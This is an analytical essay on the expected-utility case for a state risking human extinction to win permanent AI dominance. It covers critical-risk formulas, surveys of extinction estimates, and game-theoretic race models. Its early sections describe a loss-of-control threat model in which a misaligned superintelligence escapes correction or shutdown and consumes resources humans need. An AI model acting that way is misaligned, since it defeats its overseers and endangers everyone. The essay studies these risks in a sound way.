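# The expected-utility argument for risking extinction to gain permanent AI hegemony

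## What is the choice, and what do the terms mean?

The expected-utility argument for risking extinction to gain permanent AI hegemony concerns a choice facing a government or a single leader. This actor believes that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence could dominate the world for good, but that the attempt might kill everyone. It can hold back, in which case nobody gains dominance and humanity carries on with power shared among many states. Or it can make the attempt, at a stated chance of human extinction, say one in five. An actor that weighs each outcome by its probability will make the attempt if it values dominance highly enough, and the more it values dominance, the more risk it will accept.

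The reasoning comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Readers can follow it without approving of dominance, since the question is only what someone who wants dominance would risk to get it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that competition could push real officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

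### Why the prize and the danger come together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains that matter for wealth and power. Opinions differ on how soon either will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert put AGI's arrival in 2050, assuming it comes this century. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that superintelligence may soon follow.

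Being first is usually thought to matter because AI could take over the work of improving AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, all working to design the next generation. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country that began a few months ahead might then end up years ahead.

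Such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position strong enough to achieve military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Today a nuclear power can deter conquest because it could strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might remove that protection, such as finding every missile submarine, locating mobile launchers on land, and building a missile defence that stops any missiles the enemy still fires. They distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that ends it. Only a strategic monopoly counts as hegemony for this argument.

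The other possible outcome of the gamble is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off the AI they have built. The underlying technical problem is alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its operators intend. A misaligned superintelligence could be lethal even without hostility to people. Almost any large goal takes energy, materials and computing hardware, and a system that kept taking more of them could leave too little for people to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to losing control. Societies might come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not turn it off, somebody might release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards. The third route is the greatest danger for an actor seeking hegemony, because fast automated research is also its best way to achieve hegemony.

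An AI that could disarm a nuclear-armed great power against its will could also defeat its makers if its goals diverged from theirs. A weaker AI would be safer but would gain its makers much less. An actor therefore cannot count on world dominance and also dismiss the risk of extinction on the ground that AI will never be that strong. To dismiss the danger, it has to believe that somebody will solve the control problem in time, and people close to the work doubt this. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

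### Two doctrines, and people who hold neither

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of one, the "dominance doctrine", expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. They also expect the system's operators to keep it under control. Adherents of another, the "extinction doctrine", expect humanity to lose control, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result.

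Both camps think that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, and that nobody could contain a superintelligence that was not aligned. They differ in how optimistic they are about finding a reliable method of control before the system exists. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts who mainly hold the dominance doctrine still see a significant probability of catastrophe. The gambler in the expected-utility argument shares this mixed view. He believes that permanent hegemony is achievable and weighs its value against the probability of catastrophe.

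The third camp accepts neither prediction. Under what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over some or most human work without allowing one state to defeat all the others and without wiping anyone out. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, is one of the paper's clearest examples of this view. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics with narrower objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think espionage would soon erode any lead. If these sceptics are right, the attempt offers much less than the gambler supposes, even if the AI turns out to be safe.

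### The four outcomes

The argument reduces the future to four outcomes and gives each a utility, a number for how much the actor values it.

| Outcome | What happens | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (X) | People lose control of the AI and humanity dies out | 0 |
| Shared survival (S) | Nobody gains dominance and humanity survives | 1 |
| Hegemony | The actor controls a superintelligence and dominates the world | h |
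| Subordination | A rival gains hegemony and humanity survives | l |

The probabilities of these outcomes depend on two numbers. The extinction risk, p, is the probability that an attempt at hegemony ends in extinction. The win probability, q, is the probability that the actor, rather than its rival, gains hegemony, *given that humanity survives*. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the probability of extinction is 20%, of hegemony 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and of subordination 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. If there is no rival, q is 1 and the probability of subordination is zero.

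The four outcomes are a drastic simplification. They have no separate category for an attempt that fails and leaves the world as it was, or for humanity surviving under the permanent rule of machines, which Amadori and colleagues count as comparable in scale to extinction.

### Expected utility, and why extinction can be zero

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose a traveller can take a slow train that always gets her home at seven, or a fast one with a tight connection that gets her home at six if she makes the connection and at midnight if she misses it. She rates getting home at six as 10, at seven as 8, and at midnight as 0.

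If she has a 70% chance of making the connection, the fast train has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The slow train has 8, so she should take it. If the chance is 90%, the fast train's expected utility rises to 9, and she should take that instead.

The unit and zero point of her numbers are arbitrary. If we double every number and add 100, six o'clock becomes 120, seven o'clock 116 and midnight 100. The fast train's expected utility is then 114 with the poor connection and 118 with the good one, compared with 116 for arriving at seven, so she makes the same choices as before. More generally, if we replace every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, an option with expected utility E now has expected utility aE + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The options therefore stay in the same order.

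What does stay fixed is the ratio between differences. On the traveller's first scale, the gap between midnight and six is 10 and the gap between midnight and seven is 8, a ratio of 1.25. On her second scale the gaps are 20 and 16, and the ratio is still 1.25. The matching quantity in the AI gamble is the payoff ratio:

R = (H − X) / (S − X)

Here H, S and X are the utilities of hegemony, shared survival and extinction on whatever scale the actor uses. R is the difference in utility between hegemony and extinction, divided by the difference between shared survival and extinction. Because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, we can set extinction to 0 and shared survival to 1, and R then equals h, the utility of hegemony on that scale. An actor with h = 3 considers the step from extinction to hegemony three times as large as the step from extinction to shared survival.

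The only requirement is that the actor prefers shared survival to extinction, because otherwise S − X would be zero or negative. Extinction is still a loss even though its value is set at 0, because an actor that moves there from shared survival loses one full unit, the whole difference in value between the two. Subordination has the value l on the same scale, which is above 0 for an actor that would rather live under a rival than see humanity die out, and below 0 for anyone who meant the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" literally.

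With no rival, the attempt has an expected utility of p × 0 + (1 − p) × h = (1 − p)h, and holding back has an expected utility of 1. If p = 0.2 and h = 2, the attempt has an expected utility of 1.6, so the actor makes it. An actor's critical risk, p*, is the highest p at which it still makes the attempt, given its h.

### How large is the extinction risk?

Strictly, p applies to one attempt by one actor. Nearly all published estimates describe something else, usually the danger from AI development as a whole, and they differ in time period and definition of disaster.

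The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios reported this alongside older estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

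People in the field call such a number their "p(doom)", and they often use the term loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that many have no time limit. Sources can even give different figures for the same person. Grey and Segerie list Hinton at 10% to 20%, while Amadori and colleagues list him at 50%.

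Survey questions at least have fixed wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Of the respondents whose question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the version closest to p, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. Of those asked about the next hundred years, 41% did.

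Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead author, answers this concern fairly well by noting that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. The wording is a bigger problem for estimating p, because the questions asked about extinction and disempowerment together. The answers are therefore better read as upper limits on what these researchers believed about extinction alone.

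Forecasters asked about extinction alone gave lower probabilities. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38%.

The risk of an AI catastrophe seems to depend a good deal on how fast AI progresses. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports estimates that experts gave in May and June of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe could still fall far short of extinction. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress stays slow up to 2030, and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. A bid for hegemony fits the fast scenario, and would probably be among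 the more reckless versions of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the judgement that comes nearest to the right condition, though they give no number. They call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people started fully automated AI research at full speed with today's best safeguards in place. Losing control need not mean that everyone dies, so this is not quite an estimate of p either. But it suggests that an actor who takes a 5% or 10% figure from a general survey may be understating the risk of its own attempt, perhaps by a lot.

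## How much better than survival must hegemony be?

For an actor that is sure to win if humanity survives, the attempt has a higher expected utility than holding back when

(1 − p)h > 1, or in other words h > 1/(1 − p).

On this scale h equals the payoff ratio R, so R too must exceed 1/(1 − p). Solving for p gives the critical risk, p* = 1 − 1/h. An actor that keeps its own scale, with utilities H, S and X, makes the attempt when (1 − p)H + pX exceeds S. Subtracting S and collecting the terms in p gives

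p* = (H − S)/(H − X).

The numerator is how much better hegemony is than shared survival, and the denominator is how much better it is than extinction. If h = 4, these are three units and four units, so the critical risk is 75% and the actor will accept any risk below that.

| Extinction risk (p) | R must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
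| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

The required ratio stays small for extinction risks up to 50%. At 50%, an actor would take the gamble if it thought hegemony was a little more than twice as far above extinction as ordinary survival is. The median answers of 5% and 10% in the large survey of AI researchers correspond to ratios of only 1.05 and 1.11, which an actor could exceed without being fanatical about power.

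The required ratio climbs steeply once the risk of extinction passes 50%, because the ratio doubles each time the chance of survival halves. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% hardly changes the ratio, but raising it from 98% to 99% increases the ratio from 50 to 100.

The table also shows that small differences in h matter most when h is small. An actor with h = 1.2 refuses a 20% risk of extinction, since its critical risk is about 17%, while an actor with h = 2 accepts it, since its critical risk is 50%. No finite h makes certain extinction acceptable, but actors with h = 20 and h = 2,000 both accept any risk below 95%, even though they value hegemony very differently.

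The actor will not know p exactly, but the formula can cope with that. Expected utility depends on p in a straight line, so only the average matters. An actor that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should treat it as 50% and ask whether h exceeds 2. (Averaging the two thresholds in the table, 1.11 and 10, would wrongly give about 5.6.)

Such an actor still has a strong reason to find out whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 90%. With h = 3, going ahead without knowing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the actor learns the answer first, it goes ahead at 10%, for 2.7, and holds back at 90%, for 1, which averages 1.85. Even an actor willing to accept a 50% chance of extinction would therefore give up a good deal to do safety research first, provided that it did not lose its lead through the delay.

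### The same preference measured from today

People who argue about the AI race often start from the status quo instead of from extinction. They give today's world a value of 0, count winning as a gain W, and count extinction as a loss D. A sure winner then makes the attempt when (1 − p)W exceeds pD, which gives a critical risk of

p* = W/(W + D) = 1/(1 + D/W).

If extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the critical risk is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

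This is the same theory on a different scale, although the actor looks far more cautious. Suppose the three outcomes are worth +1 for hegemony, 0 for shared survival and −9 for extinction. Adding 9 to each gives 10, 9 and 0, and dividing by 9 gives 1.11, 1 and 0. So R is 1.11, the figure beside 10% in the table. In general, R = 1 + W/D, where W is the gain from hegemony and D is the loss from extinction, both measured from shared survival.

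Saying that extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good is equivalent to saying that hegemony is 1.11 times as good as survival (R = 1.11). The first description suggests a horror of extinction, while the second suggests little interest in power. An actor with these preferences has a critical risk of 10%, and so would accept a 9% chance of killing everyone but refuse an 11% chance. If extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good, R is 1.01 and the critical risk is 1%. If the gain and the loss are equal in size, R is 2 and the critical risk is 50%.

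Saying that an actor's factor is at least nine means that the actor would refuse a 10% risk. We therefore can't treat nine as a safe, conservative assumption because extinction is terrible, and then use it to conclude that a 10% risk should stop any sensible government. That would assume the conclusion, and we can't work out from the arithmetic whether real leaders have that preference. Asking people directly what risk they would accept is probably a better test than asking how many times better or worse one outcome is than another, because the second answer depends so much on where the scale starts.

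### When the actor might lose

Now let a rival win some of the time. With a win probability of q, the attempt is worth (1 − p)[qh + (1 − q)l]. Holding back is still worth 1, on the assumption that the rival holds back too. Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging gives the new requirement:

h > [1/(1 − p) − (1 − q)l]/q.

With an extinction risk of 50% and an even chance of winning, h must exceed 2/0.5 = 4 if subordination is as bad as extinction (l = 0). That is double the figure for a sure winner. If subordination lies halfway between extinction and shared survival (l = 0.5), the requirement falls to (2 − 0.25)/0.5 = 3.5. It rises to (2 + 0.5)/0.5 = 5 for an actor that thinks subordination is worse than extinction, with l = −1.

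Poor odds of winning can rule out an attempt even if the AI is perfectly safe. With q = 0.5 and l = 0.5, an actor with h = 1.5 gets an average of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 from a race with no extinction risk. That is no better than holding back, so the actor will not accept any extinction risk. An actor with the same h that was certain to win would accept up to 33%.

The badness of losing matters less as the probability of winning, q, rises. At q = 0.5, lowering the value of losing, l, by one unit raises the required value of hegemony, h, by one unit. At q = 0.9, it raises the required h by only a ninth of a unit, so an actor confident of winning can give little weight to how bad defeat would be.

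Leaders usually cite the horror of living under a rival as a reason to race, but here it is a reason not to, because the argument assumes that if an actor holds back, its rival will too. Starting a race then exposes the actor to a defeat it could have avoided by doing nothing, and the more it dreads defeat, the less attractive racing becomes. The leaders' usual argument holds only if the rival would race anyway.

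### When holding back is also dangerous

So far restraint has guaranteed survival, which is generous to restraint. Humanity might die out from a pandemic, a nuclear war or somebody else's AI even if the actor never makes its attempt. Call the probability of that r. Holding back is then worth 1 − r, and a sure winner makes the attempt when

h > (1 − r)/(1 − p).

For a fair comparison, r and p must cover the same period, and p must include any background dangers that would remain after an attempt. If p is 20% and r is zero, h must exceed 1.25. If r is 10% instead, h must exceed only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If r equals p, the attempt adds no danger, so any preference for hegemony over shared survival is enough. If r is larger than p, say 20% against 10%, h need only exceed 0.89. An actor might then make the attempt even though it would rather share power, because it believes that its own superintelligence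 is the safer route.

The required h depends on the ratio between the two chances of survival, not on the difference between p and r. Adding ten percentage points of risk raises the required h from 1 to 1.11 in a safe world, but to 2 in a world with an 80% background risk, where it halves the chance of survival from 20% to 10%. Someone pessimistic about the status quo can accept a much higher total risk, but can't generally treat a little extra risk as harmless.

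When there is a rival as well, the numerator 1 in the losing formula becomes 1 − r:

h > [(1 − r)/(1 − p) − (1 − q)l]/q.

The threshold depends heavily on who estimates r. An actor that wants to go ahead can lower it by being pessimistic about what will happen otherwise. Part of r may also come from a rival's AI programme, whose risks are hard to observe from outside.

### Critical risk before AI

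The formula for p* goes back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's theory of labour disputes, in the chapter "Economic Warfare" of *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930). Each side in a dispute can accept the other's terms or hold out for its own, but if it holds out, negotiations may break down and leave both worse off.

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, restate the theory with a buyer and a seller. The seller can accept the buyer's offer, or demand more and risk losing the sale. The highest risk of a breakdown that the seller will tolerate is the utility of its own price minus the utility of the buyer's offer, divided by the utility of its own price minus the utility of no sale. This ratio equals p* when the seller's price is replaced by hegemony, the buyer's offer by shared survival, and no sale by extinction.

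Suppose the seller values its own price at 10, the buyer's offer at 8 and no sale at 0. Its critical risk is (10 − 8)/10 = 20%. The buyer values its own offer at 8, the seller's price at 4 and no sale at 0, so its critical risk is 50%. In Zeuthen's theory, the side with the lower critical risk gives way. Here that is the seller, which lowers its price until the buyer has more reason to concede. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits the modern version to Harsanyi's *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), which restated the theory in terms of utilities. Harsanyi also showed that it leads to the same settlement as John Nash's bargaining theory, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

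A high critical risk is therefore a strength in bargaining. The probability there concerns what another person will do, and a negotiator who finds it too high can reduce it by asking for less. An actor attempting to build superintelligence faces the risk of misalignment instead. It can lower p by working more slowly or learning more, but not by making concessions, because there is nobody to concede to.

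Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, applied the idea to threats between states. His *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) reprints a March 1959 lecture in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. The victim's critical risk is how sure it must be of punishment before it complies. Resisting without being punished corresponds to hegemony, complying to shared survival, and being punished to extinction.

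The term also appears, with a formula, in Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which grew out of the same lecture series. The example there is a Soviet decision about whether to launch a nuclear attack for fear that the United States was about to strike first. Waiting is the gamble, since it ends in either peace or an American attack, while striking first has a known result.

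If Soviet leaders valued peace at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck at 0, they would wait unless they put the chance of an American attack above (100 − 40)/100 = 60%. If a first strike could destroy most American missiles, striking first might be worth 90 to the Soviets. Their critical risk would then be only 10%, and an ambiguous radar warning might be enough to start a war. Ellsberg therefore wanted to raise the Soviet critical risk, for example by moving American weapons onto submarines that a surprise attack could not destroy. In the AI case a high critical risk is dangerous, because the gamble is to try for hegemony rather than to hold back.

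Outsiders can easily misjudge another side's critical risk. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, later used the idea to examine why American threats worked on the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis but failed against North Vietnam. A threat succeeds only if the threatened side thinks the chance of punishment is higher than its critical risk. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles without endangering its regime, but North Vietnam had far more at stake in the south and would yield only if it was much surer of punishment. Many American officials assumed that North Vietnam's stakes were as limited as the Soviet Union's had been. Anyone in Washington or Beijing who tries to infer a foreign leader's h could make the same mistake.

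A high critical risk also does not guarantee success against an opponent. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a later paper that models nuclear crises as a game in which each side is unsure of the other, aims to give critical risk and resolve firmer foundations. It disputes several earlier analyses that predicted the most resolute state would prevail.

### An application to AI agreements

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) puts numbers into a model of this kind. The guarantees are devices attached to AI chips that could prove to other countries how the chips had been used, or block forbidden uses. In the model, two powers have agreed to restrict dangerous AI development, and each considers secretly breaking the agreement to get ahead. Once the other side notices, the agreement collapses into an open race.

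Cooperation has a utility of 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe have a utility of 0. Breaking the agreement has the higher expected utility when h(1 − p)q exceeds 1, where h is the utility of winning, p is the chance of catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins the race. This is the requirement derived above with l = 0. The value of q depends largely on how fast the other side can detect the violation, and with quick detection it might be close to 0.5. Aarne and Petrie assume that h is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10%. A violator would then need a win probability above 1/(1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74, or odds of about three to one, and they think good verification could keep the odds well below that.

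Their figure of 1.5 is a compromise between two views of what states want. If a state valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation, because a state that expected half of everything under cooperation could double its holdings, and one that expected a tenth could multiply them by ten. If states mostly want to keep what they have and their relative position, winning is worth little more than 1 times as much.

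The required win probability depends heavily on the choice of h = 1.5. With h = 2 it drops to 0.56, and with h = 10 it drops to 0.11, so even a clear underdog would break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a value of 2 or more would make breaking it extremely tempting, although a catastrophe risk of a third would bring the required probability at h = 2 back up to about 0.75. Measured from today's world, h = 1.5 means that extinction is twice as bad as winning is good, far from the factor of nine. Neither number is based on evidence about an actual government.

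The 10% figure has somewhat better support. Aarne and Petrie start from the survey median of at least 5% and raise it because the researchers' answers allowed for possible cooperation between countries, whereas the model uses the risk of a race without cooperation. Their definition of catastrophe is also broader than extinction, since it includes a great-power war caused by AI competition. Finally, they argue that governments would be unlikely to negotiate an agreement if everyone thought the risk was very low.

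One of their printed conditions is wrong. It says that cooperation is stable, whatever the win probability, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/h. But the greatest temptation comes when the violator is sure to win, and setting q = 1 in their own inequality gives (1 − p)h < 1. The correct condition is therefore

p > 1 − 1/h.

The two versions agree only at h = 2, where both give 50%. At h = 1.5, the printed version requires a risk above 67% for cooperation, when 33% is enough. The mistake is more serious for larger prizes. At h = 10, the printed version treats cooperation as safe above a 10% risk, but the correct threshold is 90%. With h = 10 and p = 20%, a sure winner would expect 8 from breaking the agreement and 1 from keeping it. The printed version also wrongly implies that a bigger prize makes cooperation easier to sustain. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 result, which comes from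 the inequality.

Aarne and Petrie also concede that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Setting l to 0.5 and keeping their other numbers lowers the required win probability from 0.74 to 0.61, which makes the agreement more fragile. For a state that thinks defeat is worse than extinction, with l = −1, the required probability is 0.84.

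Another weakness is that the model treats p and q as fixed, when an actor with a large lead could use some of it to improve safety. Take h = 1.5 and l = 0 again, and suppose that racing at full speed gives a 95% chance of winning but a 40% chance of catastrophe. That is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 1.5 = 0.86, less than the 1 that shared survival is worth, so the actor keeps the agreement. But if it could go more slowly, with an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the attempt would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, and it would break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make cooperation more attractive. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth a little over 0.08, or 8% of the distance between extinction and shared survival.

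## What changes when a rival may race too?

So far the actor could secure shared survival by holding back, because its rival held back too. Suppose the rival will race no matter what the actor does. Holding back then leads either to extinction caused by the rival's AI or to a world that the rival rules.

Let p1 be the extinction risk if only the rival races, and p2 the risk if both race. Holding back is worth (1 − p1)l, because the actor ends up subordinate if humanity survives. Racing pays when

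(1 − p2)[qh + (1 − q)l] > (1 − p1)l.

If the actor's entry adds no danger, p1 equals p2 and the chance of survival cancels from both sides. The condition then reduces to h > l, so an actor with any chance of winning will race if it would rather rule than be ruled, whether the extinction risk is 1% or 99%. However bad extinction would be, it is equally likely either way, so it can't affect the choice.

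If a second racer does add danger, whether an actor races depends on the numbers. Suppose an actor has h = 2, l = 0.3 and an even chance of winning, and its entry raises the risk of extinction from 40% to 60%. Racing is worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.15) = 0.46 and holding back is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the actor races.

Suppose an actor has h = 1.2 and l = 0.9, and its entry raises the risk from 20% to 60%. Racing is worth 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.45) = 0.42 and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the actor holds back even though it knows its rival is racing. It would race only if hegemony were worth more than 2.7.

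If a rival is racing anyway, dread of living under that rival is a reason to race, as leaders usually say. When restraint would have been mutual, the same dread was a reason not to start a race. An actor that considers defeat as bad as extinction (l = 0) gains nothing by holding back while its rival races, so it races at any risk of extinction short of certainty.

Much therefore depends on how bad defeat would be. If James Fearon is right that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, a nuclear power could lose the race and still be safe from invasion, which would put l close to 1. But the actor's choice depends on what it believes, and Karl Mueller points out that leaders may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if no such strike is technically possible. Both arguments appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues,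 2025).

### Tan's suicide region

The best-developed version of the pessimistic argument is by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is aligned, D is what a catastrophe costs each state, and I is the cost of the investment. S is the follower's share of the prize, and has nothing to do with shared survival. The payoffs are

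leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a misaligned AI kills the follower's people as surely as the leader's. When a state compares leading with following, that cost drops out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state prefers to lead once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

and D appears nowhere in the formula.

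Tan compares this with the value at which deploying is worthwhile in itself, meaning that the leader's payoff is above zero:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects to be worse off still if its rival deploys.

Suppose the investment costs 10, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the winner takes everything (S = 0). States will race once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 262.5. With a prize of 100, the leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower expects −200. Each state would therefore rather lead than follow, even though both would prefer that nobody deployed.

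If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead, states still race above 12.5, but deployment is now worthwhile only above about 2,500. Tan says that a greater catastrophe widens the region, meaning that states race in the same cases as before, but more of that racing is harmful.

Tan's printed condition for the region to exist can't be right, since it contains V, and neither of the two boundaries does. Setting the lower boundary below the upper one and rearranging gives, for S below one half,

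D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of any catastrophe creates a suicide region. Giving the follower a share of the prize raises both boundaries, and a moderate share widens the region. In the example, a 40% share raises the lower boundary from 12.5 to 62.5 and the upper one from 262.5 to 437.5. The region closes only when the follower's share reaches about 49%.

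In the Lowy Institute's version of the argument for general readers, states race because they regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. But in the model, a state may race even if it thinks extinction is far worse than defeat, as long as it prefers winning to losing and thinks extinction is equally likely whoever deploys.

Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That state's advantage from leading includes an extra term, D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the state puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium in the example is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. That is ten times the cost of the investment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

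Here a worse catastrophe does encourage racing, and the people who fear it most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Each side can believe that the other is less careful, though they can't both be right. The term can also be negative. A state that thought its rival was ten points *more* careful would have a strong reason to let the rival go first, but I doubt many governments think that of their main enemy.

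### The assumption behind the cancellation

Tan's result depends entirely on the explicit assumption that a player that waits does not change the likelihood of catastrophe. In Tan's treatment of nuclear war, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so its payoff from waiting is about zero and includes no share of the disaster. The loss from war therefore stays in the calculation and deters attack. With the same numbers as before, the prize from a first strike would have to exceed 262.5 for the strike to be worthwhile.

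Waiting does reduce the danger in Tan's model if both sides wait. The probability of alignment after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, it reaches 80% after about 3.2 years and 92% after about 5. At 92%, deploying for a prize of 100 roughly breaks even. If both states waited less than two more years after reaching 80%, they would therefore leave the suicide region. The risk cancels out only because Tan compares deploying today with a rival deploying today.

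The same result can also arise among firms rather than states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market is larger than a critical size, these firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Often the rival has not yet decided whether to race, and its choice depends on what it expects the actor to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both betrayed. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt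 the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if not. So it is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt rabbits, and both hunters prefer the stag.

The AI race can take either of these forms, or others. In the table below, both sides have the same values and an even chance of winning, and p1 is the risk when either side races alone. Mutual restraint is always worth 1.

| h | l | p1 | p2 | Actor races alone | Both race | Only the rival races | Game |
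|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 3.00 | 1.06 | 0.18 | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 20% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | Chicken |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.72 | Harmony |

Only h changes between the first three rows. At 1.5, each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 1.67, the one-actor threshold for a 40% risk, each side races even if its rival is sure to hold back, though both would still prefer mutual restraint to an open race. Above 4.7, both prefer the open race. An actor with h = 5 would rather have an open race with a 60% chance of extinction than a world where nobody dominates, so it won't agree to mutual restraint unless somebody changes its payoffs.

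The last two rows describe cases where each side could tolerate defeat and a second racer is very dangerous. In chicken, each side wants to race only if the other doesn't, while in harmony, each holds back whatever the other does.

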